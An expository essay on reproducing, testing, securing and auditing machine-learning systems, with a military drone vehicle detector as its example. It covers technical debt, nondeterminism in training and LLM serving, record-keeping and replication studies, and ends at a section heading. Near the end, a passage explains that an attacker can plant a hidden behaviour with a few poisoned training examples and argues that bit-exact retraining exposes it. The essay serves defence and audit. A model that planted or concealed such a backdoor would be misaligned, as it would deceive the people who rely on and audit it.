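# Reproducibility and Security Engineering for Machine-Learning Systems, with Defence as the Test Case

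## What a machine-learning system is made of, and why ordinary software practice falls short

A machine-learning system is a trained model together with the data, code, hardware, interfaces and people that make it work. Programmers write the rules that ordinary software follows, but in machine learning they write a training program that uses examples to compute a set of numbers that reproduces the pattern in them. This works for tasks whose rules nobody knows how to write, such as recognising objects in photographs. It also makes the result harder to check, because most methods of checking software depend on somebody having written down its behaviour.

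Reproducibility and security engineering developed in response to this difficulty. Its practitioners try to repeat what a system did, test the system, protect it from attack and let outsiders examine it. These skills are useful to any organisation that relies on machine learning, but especially to armed forces, because opponents will try to make their systems fail and a commander may have to explain why a system marked one vehicle and missed another.

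### From drone images to an operator's screen

In one example of a machine-learning system, a drone's camera takes a picture, a model draws a rectangle around any military vehicle, such as a tank or truck, and an operator decides what to do. *Software Engineering for Machine Learning* (Amershi, Begel and colleagues, 2019), a study of software teams at Microsoft, divides the life of such a model into nine stages: requirements, data collection, cleaning, labelling, feature engineering (choosing which properties of the data the model will use), training, evaluation, deployment and monitoring. In image models, feature engineering mostly happens as part of training. The team may have to return to any earlier stage after a bad result in evaluation or monitoring.

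Building a vehicle detector starts with deciding which vehicles it must find, from what height and in what weather, and how many misses and false alarms an operator can tolerate. The developers then need labelled images. One public collection, KIIT-MiTA, which *Federated Learning for Object Detection* (2026) describes, holds high-resolution colour pictures from drones. Each object is labelled with a bounding box and one of seven class names, among them soldier, tank and vehicle. The objects are small, the backgrounds are cluttered, and the altitude varies. Even so, *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums* (Shuvo, Panth and colleagues, 2026) argues that the collection misses many real conditions, and adds thermal and night-time images. One of the two civil traffic collections in *A Review of Vision-Based Vehicle Detection for UAV-Based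 Traffic Monitoring* (2026) consists of pictures taken from 150 to 250 metres up, looking straight down. A detector trained only on such views may do badly when the drone flies low and the camera tilts.

Training turns the labelled images into weights, the numbers that determine what the model computes. Write f(x; w) for the model's output on image x when its weights are w. The training program runs an image through the model, measures how far the output boxes lie from the human ones, and nudges all the weights in the direction that shrinks the error. It does this over and over. In effect it looks for the w that makes the following average small:

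L(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ( f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ )

Here n is the number of labelled images, yᵢ is the set of labels on image xᵢ, and ℓ is the error on that image. The formula contains no description of a tank, so whatever the finished model can do with tanks comes from the images, the labels, and the engineers' choices about the model and its training.

Engineers seldom train a model from scratch. The aerial vehicle detector in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) was trained first on COCO, a large general collection of labelled photographs, and then on COWC, more than 25,000 overhead image patches of 256 by 256 pixels with the vehicles marked. The final weights depend on both collections, so anyone who wants to account for them needs records of both.

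After training, the team runs the model on images that it kept out of training and counts the errors. If there are few enough, it copies the weights to a computer on the drone or on the ground. Running the trained model on a new image is called inference, and the hardware limits how large a model can run quickly enough. That is one reason to pick a small detector, such as the small version of YOLOv11 that Shuvo and colleagues trained (YOLO is a widely used family of fast detectors). For each image, inference produces a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. Ordinary code drops the boxes whose score falls below a threshold and draws the others on the operator's screen, with labels such as "tank, 0.83".

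Much of this has nothing to do with learning. Code has to fetch images from the camera, resize them, convert box positions to map coordinates, apply the threshold, draw the display and keep a log. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), which draws on experience at Google, suggests that a mature system might be at most 5 percent machine-learning code and at least 95 percent "glue code", which carries data into and out of general-purpose packages. The paper gives no count to support the figure, so it is best taken as an engineer's rough impression. The proportion still matters, because ordinary software methods work well on glue code.

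### Reproducing, testing, securing and auditing

Suppose the detector marks a farm tractor as a tank, and somebody wants to know how that happened and whether it will happen again.

Reproducing a result means getting it again, either by running the same model on the same image or by repeating the training. This requires the exact image, weights, code and settings. Without them, investigators are studying a similar event instead of the one they care about. Even with them, two training runs can differ because training involves random choices and parallel computation.

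Testing shows whether the system does what its use requires. A result on one tractor shows very little. The tester needs to measure how often the system is right across many tractors and tanks, in the conditions the drone will meet, and compare that rate with a stated requirement. The choice of test images can determine the result. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) evaluates six versions of YOLO and two of DETR, a different detector design, on newly collected military images taken from the air and from the ground, because models trained on civilian pictures may perform poorly on military vehicles.

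Security engineering deals with people who want the system to fail. They might put a pattern on a vehicle's roof, slip bad images into the training data or alter the weights. Mohaisen and Chen (2019), in *Computer Systems Have 99 Problems, Let's Not Make Machine Learning Another One*, argue from the history of the Internet that security has to be a requirement from the start. The Internet's designers built in no check on who had sent a message, and operators resisted the later secure protocols or adopted them slowly because of cost and overhead. Mohaisen and Chen think the same could happen with learned components, and that turning back costs more once a manufacturer has put a model into hardware. They also insist on a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants and can do. For the drone detector, it matters whether the enemy wants to hide real tanks or draw attention to dummies,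 and whether he has a copy of the weights or can only guess at them.

An auditor who did not build the system checks its builders' claims by examining the system and its records against stated criteria. This is possible only if the builders kept records. One respondent at Microsoft told Amershi and colleagues that every model had a "provenance tag" identifying its version and the data used to train it, and that every data set had a note of its origin and the version of the code that extracted it. With tags like these, an auditor could trace the detector's weights back to the training images and see whether they contained any tractors.

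Each activity is weak without the others. An auditor can conclude little from a test that nobody can repeat, and even a repeatable result may come from a model that an intruder has altered.

### Behaviour that nobody wrote down

Engineers of aircraft and nuclear reactors write down what the system must do, break that into specifications for the parts, build the parts, test each against its specification and finally test the whole. They then set out the argument and evidence that the hazards are under control in a "safety case". The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the body that advises the US government on science and engineering, cites civil aviation as proof of what such methods can do. At the 2022 fatality risk for commercial jets, a person who flew every day would go about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

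The specification for a learned component is a set of training examples, according to the National Academies committee on safety-critical systems. Ten years earlier, Sculley and colleagues made the related point that engineers turn to machine learning exactly when they cannot express the desired behaviour in program logic. The whole system may still have a requirement, such as finding nine trucks in ten by daylight. But no document states which arrangements of pixels count as a truck, so a reviewer has nothing to compare the model with. The committee proposes specifying the data instead, by its amount and the kinds of variation it must cover. For the detector, that would mean covering different heights, seasons, cameras and camouflage. It would also mean checking for accidental patterns. If most of the tank pictures came from one muddy training ground, the model may be relying partly on mud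 to identify tanks.

Engineers cannot tell what a model will do just by reading its weights. A small drone detector has several million weights and a large language model has billions, and no single weight represents "tank" or "tractor".

The missing specification matters more because engineers can't confine a change to one part of a model's behaviour. Sculley and colleagues call this "Changing Anything Changes Everything". In the formula above, every image contributes to the average L(w), and every weight can move to reduce it. If the team adds a thousand pictures of vehicles in snow, the best w shifts, and so does the output on desert pictures that nobody touched. In a conventional program, a new rule for snow could sit in its own branch and leave the desert code alone. The slogan overstates the effect, since most outputs will barely move after most retraining, but engineers can't tell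 from the change itself which outputs will move a lot. They have to measure performance separately for each kind of scene, because an average can hide a large drop in one of them.

The same problem affects the rest of the system. A threshold of 0.6 chosen by hand for the old weights may let through far more false alarms with the new ones. Amershi and colleagues describe how improving one component can make the whole system worse when the other parts remain tuned to its old behaviour. This could happen with a program that follows vehicles from frame to frame and was adjusted to the old detector's flicker. Another team may be using the detector's log to estimate traffic on a road without having told anyone. And if detections determine where the drone flies next, the current model influences which images enter its own future training set.

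Machine-learning systems can also be harder to repair. When a conventional program goes wrong, a programmer can often find the faulty line and change it. When the detector mistakes tractors for tanks, there is no such line, and, as Amershi and colleagues remark, an engineer cannot just change the parameters with a text editor. The team has to collect tractor pictures, label them, retrain the model, reset the threshold and repeat all the old tests, because retraining may have made the model worse at other things. Gathering the new data can take as much work and expertise as building the original model did. This applies only to faults in what the model has learned. If boxes appear forty metres from the true position because the map conversion is wrong, a programmer can fix the problem by editing the code.

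Sculley and colleagues warn against leaving the detector alone and training a second model to correct its mistakes, a tempting shortcut when time is short. The second model depends on the particular errors of the first, so any later improvement to the first can make the second worse. After a few layers of correction, the team may be unable to improve any part without making the whole system worse.

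### The argument about technical debt

That warning is part of a wider argument by Sculley and colleagues that machine-learning systems are especially prone to "technical debt", the programmer Ward Cunningham's 1992 metaphor for the later cost of moving fast now. Teams can build and deploy these systems quickly and cheaply, then find them difficult and expensive to maintain. The debt stays hidden because it lies in the connections between parts, which code review does not cover. Compilers can trace which pieces of code depend on which, but few tools did the same for data. In a mature system under active development, lines of settings can far outnumber lines of conventional code, though teams may not test the settings at all. Abandoned experiments left in working code are a further hazard. The paper's example comes from ordinary trading software. Knight Capital lost $465 million in 45 minutes,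 apparently because obsolete experimental code ran unexpectedly.

These mechanisms are well described, and two large companies recognised them in their own work, but their total effect is still a matter of judgement. The Google paper draws on the experience of people who ran such systems. It contains no measurements and acknowledges that the technical-debt metaphor provides no strict metric. Amershi and colleagues gathered more data at Microsoft, through 14 interviews and a questionnaire sent to 4,195 people, of whom 551 replied. Finding, cleaning and managing data was the most common challenge at every level of experience, which suggests that practice does not remove the problem. But the study covers only one company and relies on what volunteers reported about themselves. Researchers have since tried to measure technical debt by studying comments in which programmers admit to shortcuts,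 and *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software* (2026) extends that comparison to software built on large language models.

### What carries over

Software engineers have responded that teams whose systems depend on data need explicit requirements, tests and version control at least as much as other teams do. Some machine-learning researchers work in notebooks, interactive documents made for trying things out, without code review, unit tests or a record of versions. Ordinary measures could prevent many of the resulting failures.

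Version control still works if it covers data, settings and weights as well as code. Automated tests still work too, but the team must also keep test images strictly separate from training images and decide beforehand when to stop experimenting, or it will eventually select a result that looks good only by chance. Monitoring matters more than it does for ordinary software, because real-world conditions drift away from the training data even when nobody changes the software.

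*Teaching Software Engineering for AI-Enabled Systems* (Kästner and Kang, 2020) points out that software engineers have decades of practice in building robust systems from unreliable components. That practice also carries over to learned components, which will need it. The National Academies committee on safety-critical systems compared 97 percent accuracy, the best result it cites on a standard image-recognition test, with an error rate of one in a billion, which it calls a common baseline for safety-critical systems. On its face, the image-recognition error rate is thirty million times too high. The comparison is loose, because safety engineers usually count failures per hour and image tests count errors per picture, but no choice of units would close a gap of that size. The committee concludes that existing machine-learning methods cannot close it alone and that the surrounding system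 has to help, for instance with a different kind of sensor or a model that reliably reports when it is unsure. For the drone detector, this could mean adding a thermal camera and giving an operator enough time to check its detections.

A different National Academies committee wrote *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) after DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, asked how the US Department of Defense could get software that is both adaptable and trustworthy. Commercial software on the Internet faces attackers daily, but military software may run for years before it faces one, so simple bugs can survive until combat exposes them. The committee held that neither testing nor a well-run development process is enough to establish security. It recommended research on assurance cases, which are structured arguments whose evidence developers update whenever the software changes.

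The same committee declined to recommend how to use machine learning, partly because the field moves too fast for solid advice, and asked the Department to sponsor a follow-on study. It found that assurance practices for human-written software also apply to software with learned components. But it warned in the same National Academies chapter that design and code reviews may provide little evidence about whether a learned component is safe or reliable, since nobody can judge one by reading it. The committee on safety-critical systems went further and called for a new engineering discipline.

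These positions differ less than they seem to. Reviews, tests and version control apply fully to the glue code, the training program and the pipeline that prepares the images, and a fault in any of these can ruin a good model. But these practices do not let a reviewer predict from the weights how the detector will classify the next tractor. Evidence about that has to come from running the model and from the record of how it was made, and both are much less useful if a second run gives a different result.

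## Making a training run or an answer repeatable

Whether a second run counts as giving the same result depends on who runs it, what they change and how close the two results have to be. Suppose the builders of the vehicle detector report that it finds 90 percent of the trucks in their test images. Repeatability means getting that figure again from the same weights, images and set-up, or getting the same detector by rerunning the training job. Reproducibility means a second laboratory gets a consistent result using the builders' images, code and settings. Replicability means the finding holds when a laboratory photographs other trucks or writes its own training program. If a detector recognises tanks by the mud around them, its results could be perfectly repeatable but fail to replicate on a dry range.

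Albertoni, Colantonio and colleagues (2023) found in a review, *Reproducibility of Machine Learning*, that researchers used the same words for different ideas, and they recommend roughly these meanings. Some engineers still call a computation reproducible only if it gives the same bits on different kinds of hardware, so a buyer should ask what a supplier means by the word. Repeating inference is much easier than repeating training. In *Managing Randomness to Enable Reproducible Machine Learning*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, Ahmed and Lofstead note that a model may give the same outputs every time even though nobody can regenerate the model.

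"The same" also has a strict and a loose sense. Two outputs are identical if every bit agrees. Engineers check this by comparing hashes, short codes computed from a file that change if any bit changes. Two outputs are statistically equivalent if their rates differ by no more than chance would explain, even if individual detection boxes differ. If a detector finds 90 percent of trucks, its scores on two separate sets of 1,000 trucks will differ by more than about 2.6 percentage points only one time in twenty, so a larger gap needs an explanation.

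### A definition that demands the same output from new data

Impagliazzo, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducibility in Learning*, combine new data with the strict sense of "the same". They call a training algorithm A ρ-reproducible if

Pr[ A(S₁; r) = A(S₂; r) ] ≥ 1 − ρ

Here S₁ and S₂ are two samples drawn independently from the same source, r is a string of random bits shared by both runs, and ρ is the acceptable failure rate. The probability is taken over both samples and r. With ρ = 0.01, two teams that photograph the same region separately and share their random bits would get exactly the same weights at least 99 times in 100. Because the data are new, this is closer to replicability, and the paper acknowledges in a footnote that the Association for Computing Machinery's guidance would use that word.

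Shared randomness helps teams with different data reach the same answer. Suppose two teams estimate what share of the vehicles on a road are trucks, and get 0.2497 and 0.2503. If both round to the nearest tenth, they report 0.2 and 0.3. If the shared randomness r instead sets the rounding boundaries, still 0.1 apart, the teams disagree only when a boundary lands in the gap of 0.0006 between their estimates, which happens 0.6 percent of the time.

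To make disagreement rare, the teams need estimates that lie very close together, which takes more data. Impagliazzo and colleagues prove that, for such estimates, the required sample grows by a factor of about 1/ρ², and that no method can do much better. At ρ = 0.01, that means roughly 10,000 times as many examples. An algorithm with this property cannot have memorised the oddities of one sample, since another sample would have given the same output. But the guarantee covers only samples from the same source, so two teams that both photograph the muddy training ground can arrive at exactly the same bad detector.

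The paper gives algorithms for estimating proportions and medians, finding frequent items and learning straight-line boundaries between two classes. A detector with millions of weights is far more complex than any of these cases. In practice, engineers aim for the more modest goal of getting the same output from the same data, and even that is difficult.

### Why a second training run drifts from the first

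A training program uses random numbers to set the starting weights, shuffle the images and vary them by flipping or cropping. A seed is the number that starts the random-number generator. Ahmed (2023), in slides also titled *Managing Randomness to Enable Reproducible Machine Learning*, reports that the choice of seed significantly affects the quality of the resulting models. Fixing the seed is therefore the usual first step, but in one of Ahmed's experiments performance still varied widely when the seed stayed fixed and the training data changed.

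The same seed can produce different random numbers on different hardware. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, point out that ordinary processors, NVIDIA graphics processors (GPUs) and Apple GPUs each have their own generator. On a GPU, the numbers also depend on how the program divides its work. Their solution is a generator that computes the random number at position i directly from the seed and i, so the result is the same on any machine.

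Data order matters because each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. If the detector sees the snow pictures early in one run and late in another, its weights will change differently in the two runs. Shuffling with a fixed seed is not enough to prevent this with conventional data loaders, because the order also depends on how many processors share the job. A team that moves from eight GPUs to four may change the order without changing any settings. Donaghy and colleagues avoid this by fixing a single sequence of training examples before dividing it among the processors.

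Then there is arithmetic. Computers store most numbers in floating point, which keeps a limited number of significant digits, so addition can give different answers depending on the order:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the usual 64-bit format, neighbouring numbers near 10²⁰ are 16,384 apart, so adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ gives 10²⁰ again, and subtracting 10²⁰ then gives zero. In the second line, the two large numbers cancel first and the 0.1 remains. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives a less extreme example. Its program added eight numbers whose true sum is zero in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

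Training involves a huge number of such sums. A GPU spreads each one across many cores, and some operations add the partial results in whatever order the cores finish. At first this changes only the last digits, but the differences build up over thousands of steps. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), two runs of one configuration that differ only in effects this small can produce meaningfully different models.

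Results can also differ between software and hardware versions. A chip can compute a × b + c with one rounding or two, and which one it uses depends on the compiler and the machine. Apple GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, while NVIDIA GPUs keep them by default. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has a deterministic mode that replaces order-dependent operations or raises an error where it has no replacement. Its guarantee covers only one release on one platform. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) calls such settings "necessary but not sufficient" for the kind of exact rerun a regulator might want.

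Training can be made repeatable for a small model on fixed hardware. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) reports that independent training runs of small medical models on the same hardware produced weights with identical hashes. These models are a fair parallel to the vehicle detector. Finding and replacing the operation that causes variation can slow training much less than turning on PyTorch's global deterministic setting. In one of the networks, a single operation was responsible, and replacing it added about 1 percent to training time, compared with 20 to 30 percent for the global setting.

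### Why an answer can change at temperature zero

Suppose headquarters uses a language model to turn the detector's log into a written summary. The model produces one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It computes a score zᵢ for each possible next token, and the server converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the first has a 73 percent chance at T = 1 and more than 99.99 percent at T = 0.1. The server then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. At temperature zero it skips the draw and takes the token with the highest score. The same prompt should then give the same summary every time, but with most hosted models it doesn't.

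Thinking Machines multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times and got identical bits each time. This showed that the order in which GPU cores finish, which engineers often blamed for a language model's varying answers, cannot be the main cause. Operations whose results depend on that order are common in training but practically absent when a language model runs.

A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch's size changes with how busy the server is. With a large batch, each core can do one request's sum from start to finish. With a small one, this would leave many cores idle, so the program splits each sum among several cores and combines the partial totals. This changes the order of addition, which changes the last digits of the result. The server would give the same output for the same batch, but users can't control who else is sending requests.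 *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that the number of requests in the batch could affect an output, but the tokens in the other requests never did.

A change in the last digits has no visible effect unless two tokens have nearly equal scores. Then it can change which token is chosen, and every later token depends on that choice. Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. The first 102 tokens were identical in all the answers. At the next token, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City".

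This was one prompt and one model, but *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a broader test, which ran 350 requests through a smaller model, first one at a time and then in changing batches. For most of the plotted requests, the two answers matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference almost no tokens matched position by position. Such answers can still agree in substance, since "Queens, New York" and "New York City" are both true. But a summary of vehicle detections could just as well split over "probably" and "possibly", which express different levels of confidence.

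The drone itself may avoid the problem, because its batch size never changes if its computer processes one frame at a time. A ground station that pools frames from several drones could have the same problem as a busy language-model server, although it would affect only boxes whose scores are very close to the threshold.

### Fixing the batch problem, and the price

Thinking Machines rewrote the kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the GPU, so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch size. With these "batch-invariant" kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The company measured the slowdown by having a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, produce 1,000 short answers on one GPU. The ordinary server took 26 seconds, the first batch-invariant version took 55, and a version with an improved kernel took 42, about 60 percent longer than the ordinary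 server. The company said it had not tried hard to optimise the fix.

The method was soon added to vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving language models. Their deterministic modes remain slow under some loads. *Detent* (2026) measured 1.59 to 6.34 times the normal delay per token for SGLang and 2.83 to 10.3 times for vLLM. Gond and colleagues found that determinism also slowed answers for users who didn't need it. When one of 11 requests required a deterministic answer, a server's total output fell from 931 tokens a second to about 415.

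Several groups have looked for methods with less overhead. In the method of Gond and colleagues, the server generates tokens at full speed, then recomputes them in blocks of fixed size and returns to the last matching token if they differ. It checks only requests that need a repeatable answer, such as those for an audit. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to keep their shape constant. *Detent* keeps the fast kernels that are already batch-invariant and stops the server from switching between kernels as the load changes. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) goes furthest, reporting batch-invariant and deterministic kernels throughout training and inference with minimal loss of speed, though this is the Chinese developer DeepSeek's account of its own system. There has been less progress with image generators. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) found that their output could vary with the batch despite a fixed seed, and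 the researchers knew of no fix that anyone had evaluated.

Servers also vary more than batch size. They may process a long prompt in pieces, or reuse stored calculations from an earlier prompt that began the same way. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) define deterministic inference more broadly, requiring a fixed model and set-up to give identical scores at every position for the same prompt and sampling state, however the server schedules the work. They tested existing deterministic modes against this definition. On one Llama model, vLLM's mode passed all 784 comparisons. On a small Gemma model, every vLLM and SGLang configuration they tried failed some comparisons of every kind, and vLLM's mode matched in none of the 90 cases that split the prompt differently. Different scores can still produce the same answer, so this test is stricter than most users require, but a buyer can't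 assume that a setting labelled "deterministic" works for every model.

Qin and colleagues' own server passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. They also give a formal proof, which rests on stated assumptions about the compiler and the GPU. The server runs on a single GPU and is slower than the ordinary modes of vLLM and SGLang, and its guarantee no longer applies if the hardware or the compiler changes. Qin and colleagues also observe that a server that returned all zeros would count as deterministic.

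### Replaying the training of a large model

Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn tried to make a language model's entire training run exactly checkable. The model, OPEN-1B, has 1.6 billion parameters and took 29.5 days to train on 48 GPUs. Gensyn released the data, the code, a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model in mid-training) for every 100 steps, and a hash for every step. Anyone can replay a single step on an ordinary NVIDIA GPU, a standard processor or an Apple computer, and compare the result bit by bit. Replaying the entire run would take any single machine too long, so the plan is for many volunteers to check different steps.

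Donaghy and colleagues estimate that repeatable training takes about five times as long as training with optimised PyTorch, excluding the time spent on hashing. With a hash at every step, as in the released run, the system processed 169,400 tokens a second on six machines, compared with 1,136,000 for PyTorch, so it was about 6.7 times slower. This slowdown limited OPEN-1B's training to about a tenth of the text used for a comparable open model, and OPEN-1B scores lower than that model on benchmarks.

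The overhead of making training repeatable may be falling. *CertiSum* (2026) reports bit-identical training across AMD and NVIDIA GPUs, even when the number of processors and the division of work change, and often at higher speed than ordinary 16-bit training. At least some of that speed comes from its four-bit number format, so a team that needs higher precision can't count on the same speed. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes exact repetition of large models as a "tractable engineering problem", and these systems support that view. A vehicle detector is much smaller than those models, so its builders could rerun the whole job instead of sampling steps.

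### What to keep

Rerunning the detector's training and replaying one of its decisions require different records.

| | To rerun the training | To replay one decision |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Every image and label, the division into training and test sets, and the order of use | The exact image that entered the model, and the camera's original |
| Model | Starting weights, checkpoints and the internal state of the training program | The weights in use at that moment, identified by a hash |
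| Code and settings | Programs for cleaning, varying and training; learning rate, batch size, number of steps | Programs for resizing and map conversion; the score threshold |
| Randomness | Seeds, type of generator and its state at each checkpoint | Temperature and sampling state, if the model samples |
| Machine | Processor type and number, division of work, library versions, number format, deterministic settings | The same items for inference, and the size of the batch |
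| Result to compare | Hashes of the weights at intervals, and test scores | All boxes and scores before the threshold, and what the operator saw |

Some of these are easy to overlook. The starting weights usually come from somebody else's model, which may be taken offline. The boxes below the threshold matter because an investigator may want to know whether the detector missed a vehicle entirely or gave it a score of 0.59 when the cut-off was 0.60. If the drone saves only compressed video, the stored frame differs from the one the model processed.

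A language model's input includes the user's prompt, any hidden instructions from the supplier or operator, the earlier conversation and every document or tool result the model received. Saving only the question and the answer is therefore rarely enough to make the answer repeatable.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* supports much of the machine row. It got identical outputs from identical inputs after fixing the hardware model, software versions, number format and division of work among GPUs. The record also needs to be protected against later changes, usually with signatures.

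Keeping enough to replay a decision takes little storage by comparison. The weights and code are the same for thousands of frames, so the drone can store them once and attach their hash to each log entry. Only the image and the output change with each frame. If storage is short, the team can delete frames after a limited period, except those that led to an action or a complaint.

### A buyer without the weights

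A buyer who uses a model over the Internet controls almost nothing in that table. The supplier can replace the weights, switch to a lower-precision number format or rewrite the hidden instructions without changing the product's name. Donaghy and colleagues complain that companies can downgrade the models that paying customers receive, and cite a help page on which Anthropic explains why a conversation switched from one Claude model to another. If a supplier doesn't disclose a change, the buyer has to detect it from the model's answers.

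Some of the remedies can be written into the contract. The buyer can ask for a version that stays fixed for an agreed period, notice before any change, and a promise to keep old versions so that the supplier can replay a disputed answer for an auditor. It can also ask for deterministic processing of selected requests, which costs less than making the whole service deterministic. Whatever the contract says, the buyer should keep its own log of inputs and outputs, with the time and the version the supplier reports.

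The buyer can also send the same test inputs every week. A hosted vehicle detector should draw almost the same boxes on a fixed set of images each time, so a sudden change in forty of them strongly suggests that the supplier altered something. For a language model, the buyer first needs to measure how much the answers vary when the supplier has changed nothing, for instance by sending each question many times on the same day, at quiet and busy hours.

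Test inputs can reveal that a supplier has changed a model, but they often miss changes that affect few inputs. If a change affects a share q of inputs, then n randomly chosen tests all miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. With 300 tests, a change that affects one input in a hundred goes undetected about 5 percent of the time, and one that affects one input in ten thousand goes undetected 97 percent of the time. A supplier who recognises the test inputs could also answer them with the old model. Without the weights, or an auditor with access to them, the buyer cannot prove which model produced a particular answer.

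### Is exact repetition worth the trouble?

Exact repeatability is arguably the wrong goal. If an army wants a detector that finds nine trucks in ten, and two training runs both produce one, it doesn't matter whether their weights are identical. Exact repetition also doesn't show that an answer is right. It can even mislead, because a team that always uses the same seed sees only one outcome and can't tell how much that outcome depended on the seed.

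The sceptic is right that judging whether a method works doesn't require bit-identical results. The builders should train the detector several times with different seeds, report the spread, and test it on new images. A second laboratory that gets 89 percent instead of 90 has confirmed the finding. Requiring identical bits for this purpose would waste money and rule out replication with new data or a new implementation, which is the more informative test.

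However, two detectors with the same overall score can disagree on individual cases. If each misses 10 percent of trucks, they could disagree about as many as 20 percent of them, when their misses never overlap. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* notes that retrained models do get some examples wrong that earlier versions got right. Someone investigating why the detector marked the tractor as a tank therefore needs the original weights, because a retrained detector with the same overall score may well recognise the tractor.

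That argument supports keeping the weights, but doesn't by itself justify the effort of making the arithmetic identical. If the detector gave the tractor a score of 0.83 and the threshold was 0.60, a difference in the seventh digit doesn't affect the inquiry. Identical arithmetic matters for boxes very near the threshold and for long answers from language models, where one changed token can alter everything after it. Even in those cases, an auditor can more easily feed the recorded answer back into the model and check, token by token, whether each choice had the highest score or was nearly tied for it.

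Small numerical differences can have large statistical effects. In reinforcement learning, one program generates answers with the model and another updates the model's weights according to how good the answers were. Thinking Machines found that slight disagreements between the two programs' calculations made performance collapse partway through a run. Making the calculations identical prevented the collapse, but so did a statistical correction.

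The best argument for exact repetition is that it can expose deliberate tampering. Donaghy and colleagues argue that an attacker can plant a hidden behaviour with only a few training examples, and that checks which tolerate small differences may miss it. An auditor who accepts any rerun that comes close cannot reliably tell rounding error from a handful of poisoned images. If the declared data and code must reproduce the weights bit for bit, a single undeclared image that changed the weights will cause a mismatch. That protection is worth the effort when the builder or one of its suppliers might be dishonest, but the auditor still has to check whether the declared images were any good.

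## How often published machine-learning results hold up

Few published results reach the stage where hashes can be compared. Anyone checking a paper usually has to find the code, install old versions of the software it depends on and guess at settings the paper leaves out. A failed attempt may reveal nothing about the finding, since a vehicle detector whose program crashes on a new computer may still find nine trucks in ten. A detector's score may also be the result of a mistake in the test, even if the program runs perfectly.

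### Running the authors' own code

*Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2023) examined ten years of papers that used machine learning at the four leading computer-security conferences. Of the 744 papers, 298 had code. The researchers followed each set of instructions, allowing themselves an hour to fix problems and ten hours to train a model, and counted a result as reproduced if it came within 5 percent of the published figure. Only 20 percent of the 298 met this standard, or about 8 percent of all the papers.

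Most of the failures had little to do with the findings. In 56 percent of cases the code did not run. Many of the other programs ran but lacked files, settings or a usable output. One, from a paper claiming a performance boost, printed only "DONE!" Only 4 percent ran and gave a different result. When a program produced a figure that could be compared, the figure matched about five times in six. This rate can't be applied to the whole literature, because authors who publish tidy code may also be more careful in other ways.

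In *Confronting the Reproducibility Crisis*, Moulton, McCully and Hastings (2024) describe in detail how code can fail to run. They tried to repeat a survey of methods for proving that small changes to an input cannot alter a model's answer. The survey's software needed a version of Python that current operating systems no longer supply, and it could not use their new graphics card, so they found an older card, the same model the original researchers had used. The program then ran out of memory. In the end they got 16 tests to run, more or less.

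For a network that reads handwritten digits, Moulton and colleagues also compared five new accuracy figures with the originals. Three came within a percentage point, but one fell from 83.27 percent to 78 and another from 35.87 to 28. Chance could explain both gaps, although Moulton and colleagues treat them as a deficiency of the original study. All five new figures are whole percentages, as they would be if the test used only 100 images. With so few images, a network whose true accuracy is 35.87 percent would score between about 26 and 45 percent in 19 tests out of 20.

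Coding agents, general-purpose models that write and run programs over many steps, have made attempts to reproduce papers take much less work. In the summer of 2026, 1,221 participants used them to check 2,226 papers accepted at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that an automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51 percent of the papers and counted 266 papers, about 12 percent, as fully reproduced. It found at least one refuted or contested claim in 23 percent.

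These verdicts are best treated as leads for a human to check. Hugging Face (2026), the company that ran the challenge, awarded two points for fully reproducing or fully refuting a claim and one for reproducing it at toy scale, so participants had a reason to declare claims false as well as true. Different teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. One commenter on Hugging Face counted 405 claims that the same judge had marked as verified in one team's work and falsified in another's.

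### Rewriting the method from the paper

Researchers can also check a result without using the original code. Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, tried to implement 255 papers from their descriptions alone. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, give his success rate as 63.4 percent.

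Rewriting a program succeeded three times as often as running the original. This may be partly because the two studies covered different papers, and an hour is very little time to get someone else's research software working. A missing library can also stop an old program without affecting a new one. A successful rewrite is more informative than a successful rerun because a new program cannot inherit a bug from the original. Olszewski and colleagues acknowledge that rerunning the original code will repeat any error in it.

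### What papers and repositories leave out

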